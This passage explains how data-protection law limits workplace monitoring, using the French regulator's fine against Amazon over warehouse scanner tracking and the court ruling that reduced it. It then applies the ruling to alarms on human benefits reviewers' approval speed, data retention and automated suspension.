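Data-protection law limits monitoring whether or not the monitor uses AI, as a French case shows. Amazon's warehouse staff in France use handheld scanners that record their activity. In January 2024, after complaints from employees and four years of proceedings, the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, announced a fine of €32 million, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024). CNIL objected to measuring how long scanners were inactive and how fast staff scanned items, and considered it excessive to keep all the data and the resulting statistics, according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024).

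Amazon appealed in March 2024, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024). On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, partly annulled the decision and cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's digest of national rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), reports that the court held the indicators lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy and working conditions. But the court found that Amazon had broken the principle of data minimisation by keeping the indicators for 31 days without distinguishing between them or their purposes.

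PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* describes the three indicators that were in dispute:

| Indicator | What it records | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing items | It points to possible handling errors and does not force staff to work at a set speed |
| "Idle time" | More than ten minutes without a scan during certain tasks | It ignores shorter pauses and does not govern statutory breaks |
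| "Latency time" | Scanner activity just before and after breaks | It covers only a limited period |

The indicator for rapid scans closely resembles an alarm for approvals that are too quick to be careful. The ruling suggests that such an alarm is easier to defend if its purpose is to find and correct mistakes and it ignores ordinary variation in people's pace. The comparison has limits, because a benefits reviewer's records may reveal more about her than a storage scanner reveals about its user. The benefits office also couldn't rely on legitimate interests, as Amazon did, because the GDPR bars public authorities from doing so when they perform their official tasks. It would need another legal basis, such as a task in the public interest laid down by law.

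The court's objection to the 31 days is a problem for anyone who wants a baseline covering a year, although the court did not set 31 days as a general maximum. According to PPC Land, Amazon lost on this point because it could not show why it needed each indicator for that long for purposes as different as planning work, giving advice and evaluating performance. The benefits office would therefore have to decide how long it needs each record and be able to explain why. It may have to keep decisions for appeals, and the machine's logs for six months under the AI Act, but neither duty justifies keeping every click and scroll as long.

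Once the office has set the expected override rate, a cumulative-sum chart needs to store only its running total, not past reading times. A sequence model that learns a reviewer's habits from months of clicks is much harder to justify under data minimisation, especially if the simpler chart would detect the same decline.

The GDPR also restricts what may follow automatically from an alarm. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Asking a reviewer to log in again would hardly have such an effect, but automatically suspending her without pay because her score crossed a threshold very probably would.
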